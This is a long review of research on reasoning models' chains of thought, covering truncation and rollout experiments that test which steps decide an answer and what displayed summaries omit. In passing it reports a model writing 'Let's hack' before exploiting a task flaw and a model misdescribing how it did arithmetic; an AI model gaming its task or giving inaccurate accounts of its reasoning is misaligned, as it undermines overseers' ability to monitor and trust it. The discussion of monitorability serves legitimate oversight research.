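# Showing Summaries Instead of Full Reasoning Traces: Which Steps Affect the Answer and What Readers Need to See

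## Reasoning traces, summaries and what it means for a step to matter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The trace can run to several pages even when the answer is a single number, and most commercial products show the user a shorter account (a displayed summary) instead. One argument for showing only a summary is that few steps in the trace decide the answer, so the summary can omit the rest. But the relevant experiments use "decide" in at least three senses, and a step that moved the model to its answer may be of little use to the reader.

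### What a reasoning model writes

Users of older language models could get better answers by asking for step-by-step working. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish this prompted working from a reasoning model's working. Prompted working is under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form rewards only the final answer, so its working can take whatever form helps it reach a rewarded answer.

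The text helps because a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results, leave out much of the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use a private shorthand, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

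A short reasoning trace resembles a student's written solution to a math problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The trace has six steps: recall what a perimeter is, note the missing side, apply the Pythagorean theorem, compute 169, take the square root to get 13, and add the three sides to get 30.

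Traces for harder problems are longer and much less tidy. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from a mid-sized open model on ten difficult mathematics questions. The traces averaged 144 sentences. About a third of the sentences were computation, a fifth recalled facts, 15.5% were planning, and 14% expressed doubt, which included backtracking. In one trace, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and gets 19. It rechecks the arithmetic but does not explain until sentence 66 that 20 was wrong because it included leading zeros.

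Finding which parts of a reasoning trace matter requires splitting it into steps, and the text doesn't determine where one step ends and the next begins. Bogdan and colleagues split by sentence, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also split by sentence in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split at blank lines, which still gives hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, when a small model runs with extended reasoning switched on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses headings, sentences and single arithmetic steps. Because of these differences, percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. For example, a five-sentence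 paragraph with one important sentence counts as one important step out of one when split at blank lines, but one out of five when split by sentence.

### Summaries, extracts and explanations

*ReTrace* (2025) describes raw traces as "rarely readable at scale", so some condensing is hard to avoid. There are different ways to do it. An extract keeps some steps word for word and drops the others. A summary is new text about the trace, usually written by a second model. An explanation written after the answer is new text about the answer, and it doesn't have to draw on the trace at all.

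For the base-16 problem, an extract might consist of sentence 13, the decimal value, and sentence 66. A summary might read "converted the number to binary and checked the result", which is accurate but omits the initial wrong answer of 20. An explanation after the fact might be that the leading 6 takes three bits and the other four digits take four each, making 19. This argument is correct, but the trace first reached 19 in a different way.

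*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) arranges what an observer might see in four tiers: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed or summarised trace, and an explanation for users. Each tier can lose or distort information from the one before it. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper gives reasons for this concern about summaries but does not test it, because its experiments cover only internal computation and raw traces.

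The explanation a model gives after answering can differ from how it reached the answer. In a well-known example retold by Barez and colleagues, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 and found that it combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with ordinary addition. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no special access to how it made the prediction, which is a reason to expect such mismatches.

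Such explanations can still help predict what a model will do next, even if they poorly describe how it reached its earlier answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

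### The argument for showing only the decisive steps

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A few steps in the trace decide the answer.
2. A person or a program can find those steps.
3. A text that contains them tells the reader what matters.

The claim that few steps decide the answer and the claim that a summariser could find those steps need separate evidence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, conclude that only a small subset of steps causally influences a model's final prediction, and they call steps with almost no measured effect "decorative". If they are right, this supports the first claim. It does little to support the second, because they identified the steps by altering the text and running the model again, whereas a summariser ordinarily just reads the text.

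Reading a reasoning trace may not be enough to tell which steps affect the answer. Du and colleagues begin with a trace on a geometry problem in which the model doubts itself twice. In one place it suggests it may have made an error in the problem setup, and in the other that the error may lie in the coordinates of point A. The two doubts look about equally important. The general doubt did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the doubt about point A, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. This one example shows only that steps that look similar can differ in effect, and how often they mislead a careful reader has to be measured.

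Even a summary that included every decisive step might leave out what a reader needs. Someone checking a proof may want to see a routine calculation that the model gets right every time. Someone watching for misconduct may want to see a passing remark that had no effect on the answer; Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which a model wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in its task. The parts of a trace that affected the answer, the parts a reader needs to check it and the parts an overseer needs to see may not overlap much.

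### The right answer and the answer given

A step can affect whether the answer is correct, and it can affect whether the model reaches the answer it actually gave. These effects are the same when the trace ends correctly, but they differ when it ends wrongly. Suppose the model in the base-16 example had stopped at 20. A sentence that settled on four bits per digit would have made that answer much more likely and the correct one less likely.

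Du and colleagues measure both outcomes but mostly report effects on the answer given. Scalena and colleagues also track when a model settles on its own final answer, deliberately ignoring whether it is correct. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, judge every step against the correct answer, which suits their aim of producing shorter training examples. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also distinguishes a point where the model can already give the correct answer from a point after which the answer is correct at every check.

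The choice matters for displayed summaries because a summary that kept only the steps that helped towards a correct answer would leave out the error in the cases where the reader most needs to see it. The summariser also usually cannot identify those cases.

### Necessity, sufficiency and advantage

Suppose a model adds 48 and 27 twice, using a different method each time. It first writes 48 + 2 = 50 and 50 + 25 = 75, then 40 + 20 = 60, 8 + 7 = 15, and 60 + 15 = 75. If each full calculation counts as one step, neither step is necessary, because the answer is still 75 when either is removed. Each is sufficient, because it can produce the answer when the other is missing or corrupted. An editor who tested each step separately against the full text and removed every unnecessary one would remove both, leaving no working.

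Zhao and colleagues designed their measure to address this problem. They test necessity, or whether the model needs a step, by changing the numbers in that step while leaving everything before it intact. They test sufficiency, or whether the step can support the answer when the rest of the reasoning is weak, by corrupting all the earlier steps and then comparing the original step with the altered one. A step can matter in either way. Yu and colleagues use the terms differently, applying sufficiency to the whole chain of reasoning and only necessity to a single step.

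A step can also be unnecessary because the model has another route to the answer that never appears in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the square root of 144 from which researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still answered 12. A deletion test gives the same result for the double sum, even though the backup there is written in the trace.

Du and colleagues measure a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the probability of a given answer compared with letting the model continue from just before it. They estimate this with rollouts, which are fresh continuations that the model generates from a chosen point in the trace through to an answer. If 50 of 100 rollouts from just before a step end in the answer 75, and 90 of 100 from just after it do, the step's advantage for that answer is 0.4. A step that makes the answer less likely has a negative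 advantage. Du and colleagues call a step consequential when they are confident that its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1.

A step's advantage is measured against what the model would typically have written next, so a logically necessary step can have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a true-or-false expression that it gets right from any point in the trace. The model has to work out one part of the expression, but writing that step doesn't change the odds of a correct answer, because the model would have done it anyway. They regard this result as correct, and it is for predicting the model. But a reader trying to follow the logic would still want the step, and a summary made up of high-advantage steps would omit it.

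### Faithfulness and monitorability

A text is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be sound. A step can have a large effect on the answer without faithfully reporting how it was produced. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a fixed rule computes each term from the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs all five numbers to get to 42, but they don't explain how it computed 42. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when reading it back. The page would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but would mislead anyone else who read it. This is a thought experiment, and Korbak and colleagues expect today's models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses because the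 models learned from human text, though they agree that a trace can leave things out.

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect some property, such as cheating, from what the observer sees. It depends on the observer as well as the model (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026). Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, trace, final answer and reference answer for 59 security problems, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Two human judges with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained some useful information.

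Shortening the reasoning can also weaken one of the two properties while largely preserving the other. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports training three open models to write shorter traces. After training, the traces were mostly worse at predicting the models' answers to related questions, the study's test of faithfulness. But they still mostly revealed when something planted in the input had influenced an answer. The models had learned to write these shorter traces themselves, and a summary written by a second model could fail in other ways.

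### Kinds of evidence

Three kinds of experiment help test whether a few steps decide the answer. In the first, researchers cut the trace off and make the model answer at once. This forced answer shows how early the final answer is available, but the method underestimates steps that affect the answer only after more reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers missed the turn at sentence 13 altogether. The second method, rollouts, regenerates the rest of the trace from each point, which catches such turns and shows which steps change the odds of each answer. The third alters or deletes steps while keeping the rest of the text fixed, to show what the answer depends on. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction to it proves little.

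Reading tests, in which people or models see only the text and have to pick out the decisive steps, show whether anyone can find them. Observing products shows what companies present to users, which may have little to do with which steps are decisive. Testing people with a full trace, a summary or only the answer shows whether they become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A summary can help them do this even if it misreports how the model got its answer, and can fail to help even if it reports this well.

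## Truncation experiments: how early the answer settles

If a model forced to answer after ten sentences of its trace gives the same answer as it does after a hundred, the last ninety did not change it. Researchers who have made this comparison find that answers often settle well before the trace ends, though how early depends on the model and the task. They have weaker evidence that the remaining text does nothing.

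### Forcing an answer

The researchers first let the model write a full trace, and they record its answer. They then cut the trace after the first sentence, insert the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and add an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the phrase, and the researchers record both the answer and the probability the model gave it. They repeat this with the cut after each later sentence, and once with no reasoning. The series shows when the final answer first appears and whether it changes after that.

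The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments used a chat assistant that reasoned only when prompted and wrote about four sentences per question. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Reasoning that changed answers did not always improve them. On a set of logic questions, it influenced answers more than on any task except AQuA, but accuracy rose by only about one point.

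### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied the method to three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They tested the models on competition math problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token, and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence from the sentence before. If confidence after each of five sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

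The evidence that answers settle suddenly is the size of the largest rise in confidence. The definition alone doesn't show this, because every trace has a largest rise. In the median trace from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the only model and task set this figure covers, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence also spent most of the trace near either its starting level or its final level.

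The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's traces, depending on the task, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. If everything after the boundary were unnecessary, a summariser could ignore most of a Gemma 4 trace but only about half of a gpt-oss-20b trace.

However, the step that made the answer possible may come before the boundary. In the base-16 problem, that step was the decision to convert at sentence 13, which forced answers did not detect. An extract built around the boundary could include the result of the conversion but omit that decision.

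### Differences between tasks

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced answers from several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. Averaged over all four, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate varied widely by task. Counting only changes that lasted several sentences, the model changed its answer in about 1% of cases when choosing a software tool from a list and about 76% when solving a math problem with a numerical answer.

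Forced answers are also noisy. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found that the answer changed and then changed back within three sentences about three times per trace. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the answer last changed.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and found that difficulty clearly affected how early the answer settled. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, forced answers matched the eventual answer at a high rate from the start of the trace. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, they began near chance and improved gradually. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. They dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning,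 which would remove many of the easy questions and may explain part of the disagreement.

Arithmetic is a counterexample to early settling, and it suggests that a model can have an answer available early without having settled on it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models could often give the correct sum straight from the question, but they were less accurate when forced to answer partway through the working, and their forced answers stayed correct only from near the end.

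### Damaging the text on either side of the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they raised or lowered a share of the numbers by one to five, then forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

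| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary, later text removed | Altered after the boundary, whole trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary was much more harmful. But altering half the later numbers still changed the model's answer in 28% of runs, even though the intact text before the boundary was enough to produce the original answer on its own. The later text can therefore affect the answer, at least when it contains errors.

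The two conditions also differ in how much of the trace the model could use. When the early text was damaged, the model had no later text that might have corrected the error, whereas damage to the later text still left it with complete, undamaged reasoning leading to the answer. A fairer comparison would keep the whole trace in both conditions and alter as many numbers in the early text as in the later text.

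Scalena and colleagues chose numbers at random, so some of their changes probably altered statements of the answer instead of the reasoning behind it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) altered the last third of worked solutions to grade-school math problems, and a small model's accuracy fell by 76 points. When the closing line stating the answer was removed, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The effect of the stated answer almost disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters, so it may be weaker in gpt-oss-20b than in the small model.

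### Mid-guesses and real revision

A mid-guess is an answer the model would give confidently at some point in the trace but that differs from its final answer. Scalena and colleagues count an answer as confident if its probability is above the midpoint between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with the full trace. If the model in the base-16 problem had confidently answered 20 when cut off at sentence 10, 20 would be a mid-guess.

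By the paper's count, about four in ten of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces contained at least one mid-guess. Traces without a mid-guess had a median length of 428 tokens, compared with 609 for those with one and 904 for those with two or more. The link with length is hard to interpret because a mid-guess has more chances to appear in a longer trace.

Comparing separate traces for the same problem gives better evidence that mid-guesses are real. These traces tended to contain the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 (1 means identical sets). If mid-guesses were just noise from cutting the trace, they would be unlikely to recur so consistently. The overlap suggests that the model often has a definite answer partway through and then replaces it, so at least some of the revision in a trace is genuine.

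One limitation of these experiments is that the forced-answer prompt pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. Also, a mid-trace guess that differs from the final answer could be a correct answer that the model later abandoned.

A summary that covers only the steps that led to the final answer would leave out these rejected answers, such as the 20 in the base-16 problem. The wording of the trace does not reliably show where such changes happen, because sentences starting with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

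### Does the first step decide the answer?

If answers settle early, the opening of the trace might matter most. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition math questions. They treated everything before the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, as the first step, so a first step is much longer than a sentence, often hundreds of tokens or more. They then made the model answer at that point and compared that answer with the final one.

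For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40 points lower when the answer after the first step was wrong. The correctness of the two answers had a correlation of 0.60. But a hard question makes both answers more likely to be wrong, even if the first step has no effect on what follows. When Liao and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty, the gap was still 43 points for the hardest group and 33 for the easiest, but they used only three broad groups, so difficulty still varied within each.

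Planting errors is a better test of cause and effect. In one experiment, researchers took a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, and presented the result as the model's own first step. The DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 94.8% when the planted solution was correct. This shows that text early in a trace can have a large effect on the answer. But the planted text was an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which is very different from an ordinary opening.

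Liao and colleagues also gave eight models ordinary flawed first steps, written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on 53 questions. Seven of the models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy compared with starting from the question alone, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The researchers had selected errors that two DeepSeek models had failed to recover from, which should make the losses larger. But the questions were so hard that even the best model solved only 47.2% of them, which left less accuracy to lose. The losses are still far below 40 points, so much of the original gap probably reflects how hard the questions were rather than the influence of the first step.

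### What late checks are worth

Scalena and colleagues conclude that steps after the boundary have little to no influence on the final answer, but their choice of traces limits how far this conclusion generalizes. They dropped traces where the model was right without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. A trace that gains at least 0.5 is more likely to contain one big jump in confidence. The 0.5 threshold would also exclude most traces that ended in a wrong answer, because confidence in the correct answer would not have risen much in them.

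Wrong answers can settle early too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong answer took the lead by the midpoint of the trace and kept it. A summary that stopped where the answer settled would omit any later text that might alert a reader to the mistake.

The definition of the boundary also relies on hindsight. If a check near the end of a trace overturns a wrong answer, the model's confidence in its final answer jumps at that check, so the check is likely to become the boundary. The checks after a boundary are therefore mostly ones that found nothing wrong. They changed nothing in those traces, but that doesn't mean the model could have skipped checking.

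In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often checking helps. They used a language model to find every point where eight reasoning models wrote down a possible answer to a math problem, and compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer still raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and took up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

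Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested whether a small model could recover from a planted error. At 90 points where the model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer instead. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended up right 94% of the time, almost the same as without the planted error. The forced answer was therefore a poor guide to the model's final answer here.

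Zhou and colleagues also found that further reasoning can lower accuracy. At 379 places where the same model had a correct answer, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the losses on a few problems. But among traces still running after 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points over the next 2,048 tokens, and by 20 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

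### Savings from stopping early

If late reasoning rarely changes the answer, developers can save computation by stopping the model sooner. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because researchers can identify the last change of answer only from the whole trace. Kang and colleagues used a small model to detect the first written answer. The other results in the table come from probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations to predict its answer or whether that answer has settled.

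| Source | Model and task | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Large models, MMLU-Redux | Up to 80% | Similar accuracy |
| Boppana and colleagues | Large models, GPQA-Diamond | Up to 30% | Similar accuracy |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice and numerical questions | About 500 per query | Drop of less than 2% |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five math sets | 29.9% | 84.7% to 80.9% |
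| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 only | 23.2% | 70.8% to 65.0% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic | 6% | 97% to 86% |

Stopping early saves the most tokens on factual questions, where the model often has its answer from the start. On harder problems, it tends to save fewer tokens and lower accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of stopping rules on the small model's math traces, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even a perfect rule, given the correct answers and stopping each trace at the best moment, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

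These drawbacks of stopping early don't directly apply to displayed summaries. A model that stops early never runs the late check, so it may give a wrong answer that the check would have caught. If a product only hides the check, the user still gets the corrected answer but doesn't learn that the model checked its work, how it did so, or whether it had to change its answer.

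## Resampling experiments: which steps change the odds of an answer

A forced answer shows what a model would say if it stopped reasoning at that point, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. Suppose a model can solve a problem only by setting up an equation. It decides to do so at sentence 10 and then reliably finishes the algebra by sentence 40. Forced answers are wrong up to sentence 39 and right from sentence 40 on, which makes the last line of algebra look like the decisive step. But the model's chance of answering correctly rose at sentence 10, because once it had chosen the equation, it was almost certain to write that last line.

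Rollouts avoid this problem because the model finishes its reasoning each time. Researchers compare the final answers from rollouts that start just before a step with those from rollouts that start just after it, so they can detect the step's effect on an answer that appears much later.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues chose their questions so that the odds had room to change. They ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ten times on each of 1,000 math problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one trace that ended correctly and one that ended wrongly. They then generated 100 rollouts for each sentence and scored it with this formula:

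importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

S is the original sentence, and A is the final answer in rollouts that keep it. T is whatever the model writes in place of S when it resamples from just before that sentence, and A′ is the final answer in those rollouts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. If the model answers 19 in 90% of rollouts with S and 40% without it, and answers 20 in the rest, the divergence is about 0.75.

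The condition T ≉ S excludes replacements that mean the same as the original. If the original was "Let me convert this to decimal" and the model now writes "I'll turn it into decimal first", the two sets of rollouts should reach similar answers, however much the decision to convert mattered. Bogdan and colleagues use a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They keep only the rollouts where the similarity between the original's list and the replacement's is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs.

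Few rollouts pass this filter when the context nearly dictates the next sentence, and the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten do. The filter may also understate the effect of calculations. "6 × 16 = 96" and "6 × 16 = 86" are very similar by this kind of measure, so the filter would tend to discard the rollouts in which an arithmetic slip led to a different answer.

On average, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt (including backtracking) scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. The forced-answer method ranked calculations higher on the same traces. This difference is expected if plans largely determine the calculations that follow. A smaller model built on Meta's Llama gave similar results on the same questions.

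### Two checks based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components through which it draws on earlier tokens to varying degrees when producing each new one. In some heads, called receiver heads, attention from later sentences is concentrated on a few earlier ones. The sentences that received the most attention were plans, doubts and self-checks. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence.

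Both methods agreed only modestly with the rollouts. A sentence's receiver-head score had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling. For blocked attention the correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The relationship was positive in at least 18 of the 20 traces for each method, so it is probably real, but the methods would often produce different lists of the most important sentences. Some disagreement is natural, because blocking attention isolates direct effects, whereas rollouts also capture effects that pass through other sentences. The gap was large for self-checks, which attracted a lot of attention from receiver heads but had low counterfactual importance.

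### Value and advantage

Du and colleagues summarize rollouts with a simpler measure, advantage. They define the value of a point in the trace as the probability that a continuation from there ends in a chosen answer. A step's advantage is the change in value from just before the step to just after it. Unlike the divergence, advantage has a sign, which shows whether the step moved the model towards the chosen answer or away from it. Advantage is also unaffected by shifts among other answers. A step that moves 30% of rollouts from one wrong answer to another can have a large divergence, but its advantage for the correct answer is zero.

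In the geometry trace with two similar doubts, the doubt about point A had an advantage of 0.42, while the general doubt had an advantage of zero.

A gain of 0.42 is clear, but smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Du and colleagues generate 50 rollouts per step. When the value is near 0.5, that is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more between two neighboring points. Detecting a difference of 0.1 as reliably would take about 392 rollouts per point.

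They therefore pool the rollouts from neighboring points. They assume that the value stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use a changepoint algorithm to divide the trace into level stretches. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts, which is enough to detect a jump of 0.1. They count a step as consequential if its jump has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 and the algorithm can locate the jump at that one step. The algorithm found 17,310 jumps, and the 7,563 that met both conditions had a median size of about 0.31.

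To check the method, the researchers split the rollouts in half, selected steps using one half and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again, so the label is rarely due to chance. When the researchers instead tested each pair of neighboring points separately, only 10% to 36% passed again.

However, the method misses many real jumps. In simulations, it found about half of the jumps of 0.15 and three-quarters of those of 0.2. It also discarded about a quarter of the jumps that were large enough, because it could not tie them to a single step. The method can also wrongly label a step as consequential when the probability rises gradually. For example, ten steps that each add 0.05 raise the probability of an answer by 0.5, but none of them meets the definition of consequential. When Du and colleagues simulated steady rises spread over ten steps, the method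 still labeled a step as consequential in 67% of the traces. They estimate that at most about 13% of real traces contain such rises, and the share is lower for most of the models.

### How rare consequential steps are

In a test set of math answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, about 1.8% of steps were consequential. The model wrote these answers with thinking mode off, so they are ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than the long traces that products summarize. With thinking mode on, the figure was about 0.5%.

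These percentages are low partly because of arithmetic. Each advantage is the difference between two neighboring values, so the advantages along a trace add up to the final value minus the starting value. For the answer the trace gave, the final value is close to 1. If the starting value is 0.4, the advantages add up to about 0.6, whether the trace has 20 steps or 600. Unless other steps lower the value, at most five steps can each add more than 0.1, which is less than 2% of the steps in a 300-step trace.

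Du and colleagues labeled about 1.3 steps per answer with thinking mode off (2,425 steps in roughly 1,800 answers) and about 0.8 with it on (617 steps in 731 answers). An extract containing only consequential steps would usually be very short and sometimes empty.

An empty extract could mean that the answer was never in doubt or that it built up gradually. Among the thinking model's wrong answers, 59% built up gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the rise in value, and 24% arrived suddenly. With thinking mode off, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones.

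Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found a similar mixture in correct answers. They tested six models on the AIME 2024 competition problems, generating 128 rollouts per point to track the probability of a correct answer. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the correct traces contained a sharp rise in that probability within a short stretch of text. They conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. That conclusion fits the traces with such a rise, but in most of the models, more than half of the correct traces had none.

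The sharp rises did not always come where a person would expect. In one problem about walking speed, a small model's chances changed little while it set up and solved two equations. They rose much more when it substituted the result into an equation to find the remaining unknown, which most people would consider the easy part. In another problem, the last rise came at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word led the model to write down values instead of continuing to calculate.

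### Which kinds of step matter

The table shows which kinds of step ranked highest in each analysis. The rows for Du and colleagues cover Qwen3-1.7B and rank kinds of step by how often they were consequential.

| Analysis | Highest-ranking kinds of step |
|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues, forced answers | Calculation |
| Bogdan and colleagues, rollouts | Planning, doubt and backtracking |
| Du and colleagues, thinking off, correct answers | Doubt and backtracking, self-checking |
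| Du and colleagues, thinking on, correct answers | Calculation, doubt and backtracking |
| Du and colleagues, either mode, wrong answers | Stating the final answer |

Doubt and backtracking rank highly in every rollout-based analysis of correct answers, but planning ranks first only in the work of Bogdan and colleagues. It is hard to say why the studies disagree, because they use different models and divide the text differently, and one averages effect sizes while the other counts effects above a threshold. A summarizer that always kept plans and dropped calculations would rely on a pattern that may not hold for another model.

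Du and colleagues suggest that when the model gives a wrong answer, it often makes that answer up at the very end instead of building towards it. The step that most affects the answer is then the sentence that states it, and quoting that sentence in a summary would not help a reader find the mistake.

### Answers that are likely from the start

Du and colleagues also sorted traces by how the probability of a correct answer changed from start to finish. They call this probability high when they are confident that it is above one half, which takes at least 32 successes in 50 rollouts. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with a high probability at every step was 24% with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three models with thinking mode off raised the share less, from 25% to 39%.

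To save computation, the researchers excluded responses of more than 600 steps, about 19% of the total, from the thinking-mode figure. These responses probably include many of the hardest problems. But even if none of the excluded responses had a high value throughout, the share would still be about 49%, roughly double the figure without thinking.

Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to respond, but their measurements don't establish this. They estimate the value at the first step by letting the model reason all the way to an answer, which it does at length when thinking mode is on. A high value at the start therefore means that the model will probably succeed if it goes on reasoning, though it might still fail if forced to answer at once.

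A hint in the question can also settle the answer before the reasoning begins. Du and colleagues gave the model 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and most readers had judged that they had. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, a summary would therefore have no consequential step to report, because the main influence on the answer was in the prompt.

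### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be logically required and still have no advantage, because the model would have written it anyway. In the true-or-false problem that Du and colleagues describe, "not (True and False)", the model must work out that the part in brackets is False. If all 50 rollouts started just before this step end correctly, the step doesn't improve the odds of a correct answer. But writing that the bracket was True would probably have led to a wrong answer.

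Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but still needs to do. The fact that few steps change the odds of the answer therefore does not show that the others are unnecessary.

Du and colleagues also prove a formula that shows how large the difference can be. Let p be the probability that the model writes a given step when it continues from the point before it. Then:

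advantage over the alternatives = advantage ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time, and succeeds 95% of the time when it does and 45% of the time when it writes anything else. Its chance of success before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The step raises this to 0.95, so its advantage is 0.05 and it doesn't count as consequential. But the chance of success is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 higher with the step than with the alternatives. The more predictable a step is, the more its advantage understates this difference.

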